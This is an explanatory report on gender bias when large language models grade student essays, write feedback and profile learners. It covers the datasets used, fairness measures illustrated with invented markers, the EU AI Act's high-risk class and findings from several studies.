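# Gender bias in generative AI used to grade students and give them feedback

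## How AI marks, comments on and profiles students, and what bias means

Gender bias in AI marking is a systematic difference in how a large language model treats students or their work according to the student's gender. A large language model is a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that produces text in response to written instructions, called a prompt. Teachers now use ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, which all run on such models, to grade student work, to write feedback telling students what works and what to change, and to describe or make predictions about the students themselves, as in a school report, a reference letter or a forecast of who will struggle next term. A learner profile is any such description or prediction of a student's ability, behaviour, role or prospects. An AI marker is a language model that scores work, whether or not it also writes comments.

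### From essay to score

When an eighth-grader writes an essay on whether schools should allow cell phones, a teacher with no programming skill can paste it into a chatbot and ask for a grade. Used this way, the chatbot is a prompted scorer, meaning a general model that gets its scoring instructions in plain language, with few or no scored examples.

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, wrote a careful prompt for grading essays with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. The prompt assigns GPT-4o the role of an educator who is expert in grading essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. It then gives a rubric describing what an essay must do to earn each score from 1 to 6, three essays that people had already given scores of 6, 3 and 1, respectively, and an instruction to work through the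 task step by step. Triple quotation marks separate the student's essay from the instructions. The prompt also sets a fixed format for the answer, which consists of a score, such as 4, and a few sentences justifying it.

Yang and colleagues ran every essay five times, rewording the prompt each time, and averaged the scores. A teacher marking thirty essays in one evening will probably run each essay once, with a much shorter prompt, so the scores students receive are likely to be noisier than those in the study.

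A fine-tuned scorer is a general language model, often a small one such as Google's BERT, that engineers have trained further on essays people have already scored. Software adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the human scores. Unlike a prompted scorer, the trained model needs no written instructions. It takes an essay and returns a score, usually a single overall mark with no explanation. Building one takes programming skill and computing power, so few teachers have done it. According to Yang and colleagues, prompted scorers are slightly less accurate but still satisfactory with a good prompt.

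The two kinds of scorer can also pick up bias from different places. A fine-tuned scorer is trained to reproduce the scores people gave its training essays, so if those people scored girls a little generously, it will tend to do the same. A prompted scorer has had no such training, so its bias comes mostly from the general text the model was trained on and from whatever the teacher types.

Researchers usually judge either kind by its quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between two markers. It compares their disagreements with those expected by chance and weights each by the square of its size, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. GPT-4o's kappa with the human markers in this study was 0.629 over all the essays together and between 0.456 and 0.606 on single topics, a level that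 Yang and colleagues call moderate. Kappa is a poor guide to fairness because it pools everybody's essays, so a marker can agree well with human markers overall while most of its mistakes fall on one gender.

Universities are also trying AI for grading and feedback. In *Evaluating large language models for AI-assisted grading*, Saez, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used the same structured prompt to have six models grade and comment on assignments from a university course in data analytics and machine learning. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, came closest to the instructors on both grades and comments.

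### Comments and profiles

A feedback prompt is much like a scoring prompt without the rubric. In *Marked Pedagogies*, Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) asked four models to act as a middle school English teacher, gave them the writing task and the student's essay, and requested comments that would help the student revise. Each comment had to quote part of the essay and respond to it. A score can at least be checked against a human score, but a comment has no such reference point, since two good teachers could write quite different comments on the same paragraph.

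Commercial tools build this kind of prompt from a form that the teacher fills in. MagicSchool, one of the largest AI platforms for US schools, has a Writing Feedback tool with three required fields: a description of the assignment, the student's grade level and the work itself. Teachers can also add a rubric and further instructions. In *How Highly Active K-12 Educators Are Using AI Tools Like MagicSchool*, Martinez Claeys, Ribeiro and colleagues studied about 87,000 of the platform's heaviest users between May 2023 and November 2025. Writing Feedback was their third most used tool, after a general chatbot and a tool for rewriting texts. Among middle and high school teachers, it made up about a tenth of all sessions.

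A teacher can profile a pupil with AI just by typing a few notes and asking for a paragraph for the end-of-year report. Other profiles start from data. In the OECD's 2024 international survey of teachers, a quarter of those who used AI had used it to review data on students' participation or performance, according to *Teaching for today’s world*.

### How many teachers do this

Most teachers in the US and the UK now use AI for something, and a small minority use it to mark. In EdWeek Research Center surveys, the share of US teachers using AI at all rose from 34 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2025 (Langreo, 2026, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here’s Why*). It then held steady over the year to November (Langreo, 2026, *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*). Gallup similarly found that 59 percent of educators used AI tools last year (Brenan, 2026,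 *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most*).

Far fewer teachers use AI for marking itself. The best recent US source, Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), polled 545 teachers in April and May. It found that 62 percent had used AI for work and that 15 percent of those had used it for grading or written feedback, or about 9 percent of all teachers. Kenney's *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests* reports a June 2026 YouGov poll of 1,033 UK teachers, in which 8 percent of AI users used it for marking and grading. The National Education Union's *State of education* survey of more than 9,000 teachers in English state schools in February 2026 found that 7 percent used AI for marking. Among secondary teachers, the share had risen from 6 to 10 percent in a year.

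Some sources give higher figures. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (Du, Borchers and Cukurova, 2026) cites a US survey in which one in four teachers had used generative AI to assess student work. Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, summarises the OECD survey in *Using Artificial Intelligence* and reports that 26 percent of teachers who already use AI use it to assess or mark. About a third of teachers in that survey used AI, so the share of all teachers is nearer one in ten. Under a tenth seems a fair estimate for the US and England in 2026.

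Teachers use AI to describe students much more often than to mark their work. In the YouGov poll, 39 percent of AI users had written pupil reports with it, nearly five times the share that had marked with it. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal*, which draws on a large panel of teachers in England in late 2025, also gives 39 percent for school reports, and 55 percent among primary teachers. In the US poll, 41 percent of AI users had used it to communicate with parents or write reports.

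US districts are trying specialist classroom tools such as MagicSchool, Brisk and Khanmigo, but most teachers in England still rely on the general chatbots ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot. Their use of these chatbots is hard to audit because every teacher writes a different prompt. Schools are also doing little to standardise it. Ash and Senseman's *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* reports that 58 percent of US public school teachers get no written or informal guidance on using AI for grading and feedback.

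### Where gender gets in

A model cannot treat girls and boys differently unless something in its input differs between them. That something can arrive by four routes.

The most obvious source of information about a student's gender is the prompt. A teacher may write "the student is female", but a pronoun also reveals gender, as in "she finds introductions hard, so be encouraging". MagicSchool's feedback form has no field for gender, but a teacher can type a sentence like that in the box for extra instructions.

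A school database can supply a student's gender without the teacher typing it. Tan and colleagues describe databases that join test scores, attendance and disciplinary records to gender, race and family income, and companies can build learner profiles from them. A feedback tool with access to such records could add the student's gender to every prompt.

A student's name can also reveal gender to the model, and it is easy to overlook because it usually sits at the top of the page that the teacher pastes in. An explicit cue is a direct statement or sign of identity in the prompt, such as a label, pronoun or name. Schools can remove these cues, as Saez and colleagues did by stripping all identifying details from their students' assignments before any model received them. This is similar to blind marking, where the marker does not know whose work it is.

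Blind marking hides the student's name but leaves implicit cues to gender in the essay itself, such as gendered words, subject matter and style. Du and colleagues selected 600 school essays that contained gendered vocabulary, but fewer than one word in a hundred in these essays was gendered. Many of the gendered words had nothing to do with the writer's own gender. For example, one student, arguing about whether people need cars, describes shouting at a mother who refuses to buy one. Another imagines a woman fixing her hair in a driverless car on the way to work.

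Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to infer the gender of each essay's writer and allowed it to answer "uncertain". It named a gender for only about 8 percent of essays, and was right about 92 percent of the time when it did. So most school essays contain no clear sign of the writer's gender. A scorer can still mark down a habit of style that is more common among boys, even if nothing in the process identifies the writer as a boy.

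### Two meanings of bias

Researchers use "bias" in two senses. In the first, a marker is biased if it gives different scores to groups of students whose work is equally good. Researchers usually treat work as equally good if human markers gave it the same score, and the difference that remains in the AI's scores is the matched score gap. In the second, a marker is biased if it treats the same piece of work differently when only the student's stated identity changes. Researchers test for this with an identity swap, in which they submit the work twice, changing only the stated identity, and compare the results.

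Comparing girls' and boys' average scores can reveal a gap that swapping gender labels does not. In an invented example, four girls and four boys write essays, and human markers give all eight a 4. Marker A gives the same scores, except that it takes off a point when an essay has no paragraph breaks. One girl and three boys left them out, so the girls average 3.75 and the boys 3.25. Swapping the gender labels changes none of these scores because Marker A ignores the labels.

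Marker B has the same rule about paragraphs, but it also adds half a point whenever the prompt states that the student is male. This raises the boys' average to 3.75, the same as the girls'.

| | Marker A | Marker B |
|---|---|---|
| Girls' average | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Boys' average | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| Change when an essay's label goes from "female" to "male" | none | +0.5 |

Marker A passes the identity swap test but has a matched score gap. Marker B has no such gap, but it would give every essay a different score under the other gender label. A company could truthfully advertise either marker as having passed a bias test.

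Whether Marker A has done anything wrong is debatable, because paragraphs may matter and the human markers may have been too lenient about them. A matched score gap uses the human scores as the standard, so any bias in them affects the result. The identity swap needs no such standard, so it is the natural test for comments, which have no correct answer to compare with. However, it doesn't test how the AI treats essays that differ in more than their label, as girls' and boys' essays often do. It also needs a check on chance, because the same prompt can produce different comments on two runs.

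### The essays behind the evidence

Much of the research uses the PERSUADE corpus, a public collection of about 25,000 argumentative essays by US students in grades 6 to 12, on 15 topics. Trained markers gave each essay an overall score from 1 to 6, using a rubric from the SAT, the US college admissions test. The corpus also records students' gender, race and first-language background, though not for every topic. Researchers use it often because few other sets of school essays combine human scores with that much information about the writers.

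A second collection, known as ASAP 2.0 or AES 2.0, contains about 24,000 argumentative essays and became public through a competition on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. Some of its essays are also in PERSUADE, so a finding that appears in both collections is weaker confirmation than it would be if they shared no essays.

Yang and colleagues took their essays from PERSUADE. They dropped topics that asked students to write about a source text, because the corpus doesn't include the texts, and topics without demographic data. That left six topics and 5,592 essays for the test itself, 2,895 by girls and 2,697 by boys. Tan and colleagues used 600 PERSUADE essays by eighth-graders, half on community service and half on a supposed face on Mars. Du and colleagues chose 600 essays with gendered words from AES 2.0.

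This narrow base limits how widely the results apply. All the PERSUADE essays are arguments by American teenagers and preteens, so we can learn little from them about lab reports, fiction or work in other languages. The essays are also public, so newer models may have been trained on some of them, possibly along with their scores. That could make an AI marker look closer to human markers than it would on new student work. The gender comparisons by Yang and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues use only two categories, female and male, which leaves out any student who is neither.

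## Three views of AI marking and gender

Researchers disagree about what schools should do with this evidence. Some hold that language models spread social stereotypes, so schools should not use them to assess students or tailor teaching without audits and a person in control. Others reply that teachers are biased too, and that a machine could mark more fairly if it isn't given the student's identity. A more technical view, which originated in the testing industry, is that the gender gaps are mostly small and differ between systems, so every system needs regular checks.

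### Stereotypes at scale

Supporters of human control argue that models learn stereotypes from the human text they are trained on. "They are picking up on the biases that humans exhibit," Mei Tan told The Hechinger Report, a US education news outlet. If a teacher asks a model to adapt its comments to a girl, the model may draw on what people tend to write to and about girls, which can have little to do with how that girl learns to write.

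Tan and colleagues call the result a "Marked Pedagogy", meaning a systematic shift in how a model teaches when the prompt mentions a student's trait. The word "marked" comes from linguistics. American society tends to treat white people and men as the norm, so only other groups get a label. In their test, models wrote more affectionately and less critically about the same essay when the prompt described the student as female. Tan and colleagues argue that such comments reflect judgments of a student's potential as well as the essay, and so set lower limits for some students than for others.

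They write that adapting to a student may well be better than ignoring who the student is, but they object that nobody has deliberately chosen how the models adapt. Most platforms do not disclose how they prompt the model or what teaching priorities guide it, so teachers cannot see the approach or correct it. Tan found the models' comments rather discouraging and focused on corrections even when the models had no information about the student. Tan told The Hechinger Report that "humans should be in control" and recommended that teachers review AI comments before students see them. That would reduce the speed that makes the tools attractive.

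Tan and colleagues also predict that larger models will not solve the problem, because earlier research found similar biases across several model families and generations. Their own results cannot settle this, since none of the four models they tested is newer than 2024.

Du and colleagues set a stricter standard. They consider a model biased if its feedback varies systematically when only the student's gender changes, even if the difference is a harmless-looking one in tone. They tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, and concluded that bias is "not a hypothetical risk but a measurable reality". Replacing male words in an essay with female ones shifted the feedback from all six, so blind marking would not necessarily remove the problem. Du and colleagues also cite evidence that teachers tend to forward AI feedback with few changes. If so, Tan's recommended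 review may be weak in practice. Du and colleagues want developers to test for bias before a tool reaches classrooms.

The bluntest statement of this view concerns race. In *GenAI is Racist. Period*, Mishra, Warr and Oster (2024) gave five models two passages by an imaginary seventh-grader that differed in one word: the student warms up for studying with either "rap" or "classical" music. Each model responded to each passage 50 times. Every model gave the classical version a higher average score, but the difference was statistically significant only for GPT-4 Turbo, at 1.7 points out of 100. Mishra and colleagues conclude that even a slight cue can change a mark.

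Critics replied that musical taste is a doubtful stand-in for race, and that a model may simply have learned to associate classical music with good study habits. Furze reports in *Racist, Robotic, and Random* that the three researchers accepted the point and wrote a follow-up. The criticism weakens their claim that the models were responding to race, but part of their argument stands, because a student's taste in music should not affect the mark for any reason. Tests that use gendered words as implicit cues have a similar problem, since many of those words reveal nothing about the writer.

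### The EU's high-risk class

The European Union has written a version of this caution into law. Its AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, and Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 3(b), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes", including when those outcomes steer a student's learning. It applies to educational and training institutions at all levels, from nursery schools to adult education. *Recital 56* in the Act's preamble, published by the European Commission, gives the reasons. Badly designed systems may "perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination, for example against women", and their judgements can affect a person's education, career and livelihood.

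Companies may sell systems labelled high-risk, but Articles 10 and 14 of the Act require them to examine their training data for biases likely to cause discrimination and to design the systems so that people can oversee them.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). The date moved partly because Europe's standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The Council of the EU gave the change final approval in June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports.

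Whether a particular tool falls into the class depends largely on what people will do with its output. The European Commission gives examples on its help site for the Act, including these:

| What the tool does | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proposes grades for tests, quizzes or assignments that count towards a final mark | Yes | It affects the final evaluation |
| Writes end-of-unit progress reports, which the teacher later uses when deciding grades | Yes | It affects the final evaluation indirectly |
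| Corrects a student's pronunciation, for the student's use only | No | Teachers do not grade with it |
| Averages marks that the student has already received | No | It does a narrow calculation |
| Flags odd patterns in a teacher's past grading | No | A person investigates, and it does not replace the teacher's judgement |

The class therefore covers scoring better than comments. A tool that only helps students revise a draft seems to fall outside it, even though Tan and colleagues and Du and colleagues found their differences in that kind of feedback. A general chatbot is also hard to place, because the wording depends on what a system is intended for, and companies offer ChatGPT or Gemini for almost anything.

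The Act exempts some systems from the high-risk class if they do only minor or preparatory tasks, but not if they profile people. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that AI systems used in education often process personal data to analyse or predict a student's academic path. This is profiling, so a system in the education class that does it is always high-risk, however minor its task.

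### A blind machine could be fairer

Teachers don't have to pass a bias test before marking essays, yet human grading is "hardly immune to unfairness", as Heinrich, Baily and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*. Instructors often leave their criteria unstated, grow less consistent as they tire, and let their impression of a student affect the grade. A model receives the same written instructions for every answer. Anyone can read those instructions, and the instructor can leave out the student's name. If a student complains, the instructor can run the same answer through the model again, whereas a teacher can't recreate the mood in which they first marked it.

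Their argument accompanies a randomised trial in four undergraduate classes in 2023 and 2024. For each short-answer question, the instructor graded about ten randomly chosen answers by hand. GPT-4 then graded the rest, using a prompt that contained the hand-graded answers, the question and the grading principles. The trial covered 271 students and 3,080 answers. Students could ask for a human to regrade any answer, and they did so slightly less often when GPT-4 had graded it. But they rarely asked in either case, and the instructors had warned them that a regrade could lower the mark.

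This is decent evidence that a model can stand in for an instructor on short answers, but not that the model is fairer. Heinrich and colleagues say they did not design the study to examine favouritism. They broke down the results by test scores and by whether the student's parents had been to college, but not by gender. The case for fairness therefore rests on reasoning about how the model works, and some of that reasoning is shaky.

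A model's grades can vary from run to run, so they are less repeatable than Heinrich and colleagues suggest. The ten sample grades can also pass on the instructor's own biases, much as training essays do for a fine-tuned scorer. More importantly, consistent marking can still be unfair. Marker B, in the earlier example, favoured boys with perfect consistency, and hiding names would not change Marker A's gap between girls and boys.

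Furze, who runs courses on AI for educators, objects to comparing AI with teachers at all. Furze concedes that AI is fast and marks the same way at 9 am and 7 pm, but still opposes using it for grades. Furze argues that people can examine their own prejudices and change, while a model cannot examine itself and even its makers only partly understand how it works. One company's model can also reach far more students than one teacher. And a marker that is less biased on average may still be worse for some students, such as autistic students whose stories don't follow the expected structure.

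The last of these points is the strongest, because averages can hide harm to a small group. The others are less convincing. A teacher who could reflect on a prejudice may never do so. A model is also much easier to test than a teacher, since a researcher can give it the same essay a thousand times under different names without the test affecting how it marks. Scale can also help, because a company that finds a bias can correct it for every school at once.

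Tan and colleagues partly agree with Heinrich and colleagues about teachers. They cite research in which teachers gave minority students more praise and less criticism, and judged girls' work against lower expectations. If models learned their stereotypes from people, there is little reason to assume that people are the safer choice. But a model could also exaggerate what it learned, so researchers need to measure bias in both and compare them.

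### Small gaps and routine checks

Testing companies have scored essays by computer for years, and their researchers tend to measure a gender gap before interpreting it. *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?* (Kwako and Ormerod, 2024) is by two researchers at one of these companies, Cambium Assessment. They trained XLNet, a language model from 2019, to score essays from the PERSUADE corpus. Compared with human markers, the model was more generous to girls than to boys, by 0.06 of a standard deviation. They call the effect small and conclude that the results "reinforce the need for continued fairness analyses".

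Kwako and Ormerod claim only that the model differs from human markers. They accept that it could be fairer than the human markers, whose scores may themselves be biased. Human markers already give girls higher average scores than boys, and a model that widens this difference may be adding a bias or correcting one that favoured boys. Researchers would need a set of test questions already known to be fair to both groups to tell which, and no public dataset of student essays has one.

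The critics' own data provide the best argument for routine checks. Stating a student's gender changed the feedback of three of Du and colleagues' six models and had no detectable effect on the other three. In Tan and colleagues' test, names alone had smaller and less consistent effects than labels. The scores Mishra and colleagues collected differed significantly in one model out of five. If bias depends this much on the model, the prompt and the kind of cue, a general verdict on AI marking is of little use to a school choosing a product. The school needs results for that product, set up the way its teachers will use it, and new results when the company changes the model.

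Test publishers already check automated scorers against human markers, and they could add a fairness analysis to those checks. Under common guidelines, an automated scorer should reach a quadratic weighted kappa of at least 0.7 with human markers, and its average score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of theirs. XLNet met both guidelines overall but missed the second on three of the fifteen topics. A fairness analysis would also measure the matched score gap between girls and boys, and a company can run one before any student receives a mark.

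Few teachers who use a chatbot have the hundreds of human-scored essays needed to check its marks for gender bias, and its comments have no human score to compare with. Routine analysis is therefore much better suited to state exams than to the informal marking and report-writing that teachers do with general chatbots.

A small gap can still be harmful, as Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge. In a large exam, a small shift in scores affects many students, and some of them may miss a pass they need to graduate. If boys' scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is their average score, lowering every boy's score by 0.06 of a standard deviation would fail about 2,400 more boys in every 100,000. The number would be lower if the pass mark were far from the average.

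### Where the views divide

These views are more compatible than they seem, partly because the researchers studied different tasks. Tan and colleagues looked at comments from models that had been given information about the student, Heinrich and colleagues looked at grades for short answers, and Kwako and Ormerod looked at a scorer trained for a single job. A model could score anonymous essays fairly and still write stereotyped comments once a teacher mentions that the student is a girl. All three groups also want some human checking. Even Heinrich and colleagues, who are the most enthusiastic about AI grading, let students appeal to a person.

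Views on what the checking should involve conflict. Teacher review catches stereotyped comments only if the teacher notices them, and a teacher who knows the student can put bias back into a mark that was made blind. Blind marking also rules out the thoughtful personalisation that Tan and colleagues want. To compare girls' marks with boys', an auditor needs the gender information that must be hidden from a blind marker.

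EU lawmakers have partly addressed that last problem. The 2026 amendment lets developers process certain sensitive data to detect bias, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a legal guide for education technology. This should help most with audits for racial or disability bias, since gender is not one of the specially protected categories in EU data protection law.

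The choice between the views depends on the answers to seven questions:

- Do AI markers score girls and boys differently when human markers rated their work the same, and by enough to change grades?
- Does a model mark the same work differently when it can tell the student's gender?
- Do girls and boys get different advice in written feedback, or just a different tone?
- Do students learn less when they get more praise and less criticism?
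- Do models describe equally able girls and boys differently in reports, references and predictions?
- Are AI markers more or less biased than the teachers who would otherwise do the work?
- Do hidden names, better prompts, retraining or human review actually reduce the bias?

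## Do AI scores favour girls or boys whose work is equally good?

The clearest result so far is a small advantage for girls. On a scale of 1 to 6, one fine-tuned scorer gave girls about 0.06 points more than boys whom human markers had scored the same. Much of that gap could come from chance variation in the human scores, and other fine-tuned scorers have shown little or no gender gap. Tests of chatbots have also found small gaps, but these are harder to interpret because some tests compare girls' and boys' averages without checking whether the essays were equally good, and some do not show which gender gained.

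### How researchers measure a gap

Testing companies usually start with the standardized mean difference. They subtract the average human score from the average AI score, then divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, which measures how widely those scores spread. If human markers average 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the AI averages 3.1, the result is 0.1. The usual limit of 0.15 comes from a 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (Wilkens, Cardon and colleagues, 2026) extends that framework and applies it to a French language exam.

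The limit is a loose check on gender bias. A marker could score girls 0.3 of a standard deviation too high and boys 0.3 too low, and the two errors would cancel out in the overall figure. Calculating the figure separately for each gender helps, but the figure for girls could still be just under the upper limit and the figure for boys just above the lower one, a gap of nearly 0.3.

Exact matching compares girls and boys more directly. Researchers compare the AI scores of girls and boys who got the same score from human markers, then combine the results across all the human scores. They do this by weighting the essays so that the girls' and boys' essays have the same mix of human scores, without having to pair up individual students. The remaining difference between the girls' and boys' AI scores is the matched score gap.

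An invented example shows why matching matters. Suppose 100 girls and 100 boys write essays, and human markers give every essay a 2, 3 or 4:

| Human score | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 |

Two AI markers that can give fractions of a point then score the same essays. Marker C gives every boy the same score as the human markers did and every girl 0.1 more than they did. Marker D does not use gender but moves scores toward the middle, so each 2 becomes a 2.5 and each 4 becomes a 3.5.

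| | Human markers | Marker C | Marker D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls' average | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Boys' average | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| Girls' lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Matched score gap | – | 0.1 | 0 |

Marker C adds 0.1 to the girls' lead, and matching recovers exactly that amount. Marker C would still pass the usual check, because its standardized mean difference is only 0.06 overall and 0.13 for girls alone. Marker D gives the same mark to any girl and boy with the same human score, although it looks biased against girls because it halves their lead. Girls lose more points only because more of them had a 4, which Marker D lowers.

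*Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2024) defines two further measures using the AI's error on each essay, which is the AI score minus the human score. The overall score difference is the share of the variation in these errors that students' demographic traits explain. The conditional score difference is the additional share that the traits explain after accounting for the human score.

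For Marker D, gender explains about 7 percent of the variation in errors, but none after accounting for the human score. The overall measure therefore gives a false positive for gender bias, which the conditional measure avoids. For Marker C, gender still explains about 93 percent of the variation after accounting for the human score.

These measures are easy to misread. The 93 percent is the share of the variation in Marker C's errors that gender explains, not the size of the bias. It is so high only because Marker C makes no other errors. A real scorer is often wrong by half a point or more for reasons unrelated to gender. If its errors had a standard deviation of 0.6 points and it gave girls the same 0.1-point bonus, gender would explain less than 1 percent of the variation in its errors.

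Researchers also use the name "overall score difference" for two different measures. Yang, Raković and colleagues keep the sign of each error, so their measure separates scores that are too high from scores that are too low. Huang and Wilson (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, drop the sign, so their measure can show that AI scores are further from human scores for one group, but not whether the errors raise or lower that group's scores.

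Equalized odds, a measure from machine learning, compares girls and boys at each score on the scale separately. Among essays that human markers gave a 4, the AI should give a 4 to the same share of girls' essays as of boys'. Among essays that human markers gave any other score, it should mistakenly give a 4 to girls and boys equally often. If the AI gives a 4 to 80 percent of the girls who earned one and 70 percent of the boys who did, the gap is 0.10. This measure can reveal an advantage at a single grade boundary that an average over the whole scale would hide.

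### A fine-tuned scorer that favoured girls

Kwako and Ormerod used exact matching in their 2024 study of XLNet. They trained the model on 12,422 PERSUADE essays, used another 3,106 to choose the best version, and tested it on 10,356 that were not used in either step. The model gave the same score as the human markers on 67 percent of the test essays. Its quadratic weighted kappa with the human scores was 0.864, higher than the 0.745 between pairs of human markers in the corpus.

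Among students with the same human scores, XLNet scored girls 0.06 of a standard deviation above boys and Black students 0.07 below White students. Both gaps were statistically significant, so they are unlikely to be due to chance in which essays were chosen. XLNet also scored English learners and students from poorer families each 0.10 below their classmates, but those estimates were less certain and not statistically significant.

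The gender gap favoured girls on all fourteen topics that had enough essays to test, by 0.04 to 0.14 of a standard deviation. None of the fourteen gaps was statistically significant alone, but they would be unlikely to all favour girls by chance.

XLNet widened differences that already existed in the human scores. Human markers gave girls an average of 3.43 and boys 3.20, and White students 3.42 and Black students 3.12.

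*Augmenting AI Scoring of Essays with GPT-Generated Responses* (Zhang, Badola and colleagues, 2026) reports standard deviations of between 0.81 and 1.20 points for human scores on seven PERSUADE topics. The gap of 0.06 of a standard deviation is therefore worth between 0.05 and 0.07 of a point, or about a quarter of the lead that girls already had.

If a scorer gives only whole points, an average gap of 0.06 means that about six in every hundred girls get one point more than they would if scored like boys with the same human score. XLNet disagreed with the human score on about 33 in every hundred essays, so the scorer's ordinary errors matter much more than gender for an individual student. Over thousands of students, though, a gender gap remains after the ordinary errors have largely cancelled out.

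Kwako and Ormerod also tested whether the scorer contained information about students' identities. XLNet converts each essay into a long list of numbers, which a final layer combines into a score. They replaced that layer and trained the new one to predict the writer's gender from the same numbers, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They repeated this for race, first-language status, family income and disability.

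The guesses about gender were poor but better than chance. Kappa was around 0.2 on most topics and never above 0.3. With equal numbers of girls and boys, a kappa of 0.2 means guessing right about 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Separate XLNet models trained only to guess gender from the full text did little better, with a top kappa of 0.32. Guessing from essay length alone gave a kappa of 0.06, and combining length, word length, sentence count and readability gave 0.11. So the numbers behind the score contain a little information about gender that these simple features don't fully account for.

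This does not prove that XLNet uses gender when it scores. Girls' essays got higher scores on average, so any number that tracks quality will also help a little in guessing gender, and Kwako and Ormerod did not adjust for that. The gender signal is also weak. When researchers asked GPT-4o to identify the writer's gender, it named one for only about 8 percent of essays. First-language status was sometimes much easier to detect. For essays on distance learning, XLNet's numbers could be used to identify English learners with a kappa of 0.75.

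Other fine-tuned and older scorers have shown a smaller gender gap. Yang, Raković and colleagues tested nine scoring methods, including two based on BERT, on 20,626 PERSUADE essays and found relatively few biases by gender and many more by family income. Wilkens and colleagues tested eight types of model on a collection of 27,000 French exam essays and found no gender bias on three measures, including overall and conditional score differences.

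These results are more compatible with Kwako and Ormerod's than they seem. A gap of 0.06 points would explain only about 0.25 percent of the variation in errors if those errors had a standard deviation of 0.6 points. With about 1,700 essays per topic, Yang, Raković and colleagues could easily have missed so small an effect. Training data may also matter. In *AI Gender Bias, Disparities, and Fairness*, Latif, Zhai and Liu (2023) examined whether scorers trained on mixed-gender data behave differently from those trained on one gender's work.

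### Chatbots are harsher, and harder to judge

In the largest test of a prompted scorer described here, Matt Johnson and Mo Zhang of ETS, a US testing organisation, gave GPT-4o 13,121 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. The prompt included the scoring guide that human markers had used, but no sample essays and no information about the students. The researchers shared a draft of their study with The Hechinger Report in 2024.

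GPT-4o's marks averaged 2.8, compared with 3.7 from human markers. It gave the top mark, a six, only three times, while human markers gave it 732 times.

Asian American students' average score fell by about 1.1 points, from 4.3 under human marking to 3.2 under AI marking, while the averages for White, Black and Hispanic students each fell by about 0.9. Johnson and Zhang wrote that this "doesn't seem fair" and could not explain it. The Hechinger Report published their figures by race but not by gender.

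The effect seen in Marker D may explain part of the Asian American penalty. Asian American students had the highest human scores of any group, so they probably had more sixes that could be lowered. The Hechinger Report also raises this possibility. Comparing Asian American students with others who had the same human score would show how much of the penalty remains.

The same effect could hide a gender gap. Girls get higher human scores than boys on these essays, so a chatbot that almost never awards a 6 will probably lower girls' scores more than boys' on average. This could happen even if the chatbot slightly favours girls over boys with equally good essays, and comparing the average drops would then wrongly suggest that it favours boys.

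AI systems can also differ in whether they mark the same group of students harshly or leniently. On an English test, ETS's older scorer, e-rater, tended to give students from Korea, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong higher marks than human markers did. A BERT-based scorer built for a 2021 competition did the same for Asian American students' answers to reading questions. A gap in one AI marker is therefore weak evidence about another, even for the same group of students.

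Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, did report results by gender. They work for or with the Learning Agency, which helped create the ASAP 2.0 essay collection. They had GPT-4o score about 5,200 essays from a part of the collection that had never been public, so the essays could not have been in GPT-4o's training data. Their prompt also gave more guidance than the one ETS used, including a sample essay for each score and the percentage of essays that usually get that score.

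GPT-4o still bunched its marks, giving more threes and fours than people did and no sixes. Girls' and boys' average AI scores differed by 0.078 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. Burleigh and colleagues considered the difference too small to matter in practice because they had set the threshold for practical importance at 0.5.

That bar is too high for a fairness test. If girls and boys wrote equally well, a marker could take almost half a standard deviation off every boy's score and still pass. The 0.078 figure is also a difference between raw averages, so it is weak evidence about how GPT-4o scores girls and boys whose essays are equally good. In PERSUADE, which shares some essays with ASAP 2.0, human markers scored girls roughly 0.2 of a standard deviation higher than boys. If girls have a similar lead under human marking in ASAP 2.0, GPT-4o narrowed it. This could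 be because GPT-4o was harder on girls, or because its marks followed quality too loosely to pick up a real difference between the groups. As a next step, Burleigh and colleagues suggest comparing students whose work is equally good.

*Operationalizing Automated Essay Scoring* (Plasencia-Calaña, 2025) makes this kind of comparison using equalized odds. It tests GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-4o, and a conventional scorer trained on features such as word choice and readability. It reports the gender gap for both at each score on nine PERSUADE topics.

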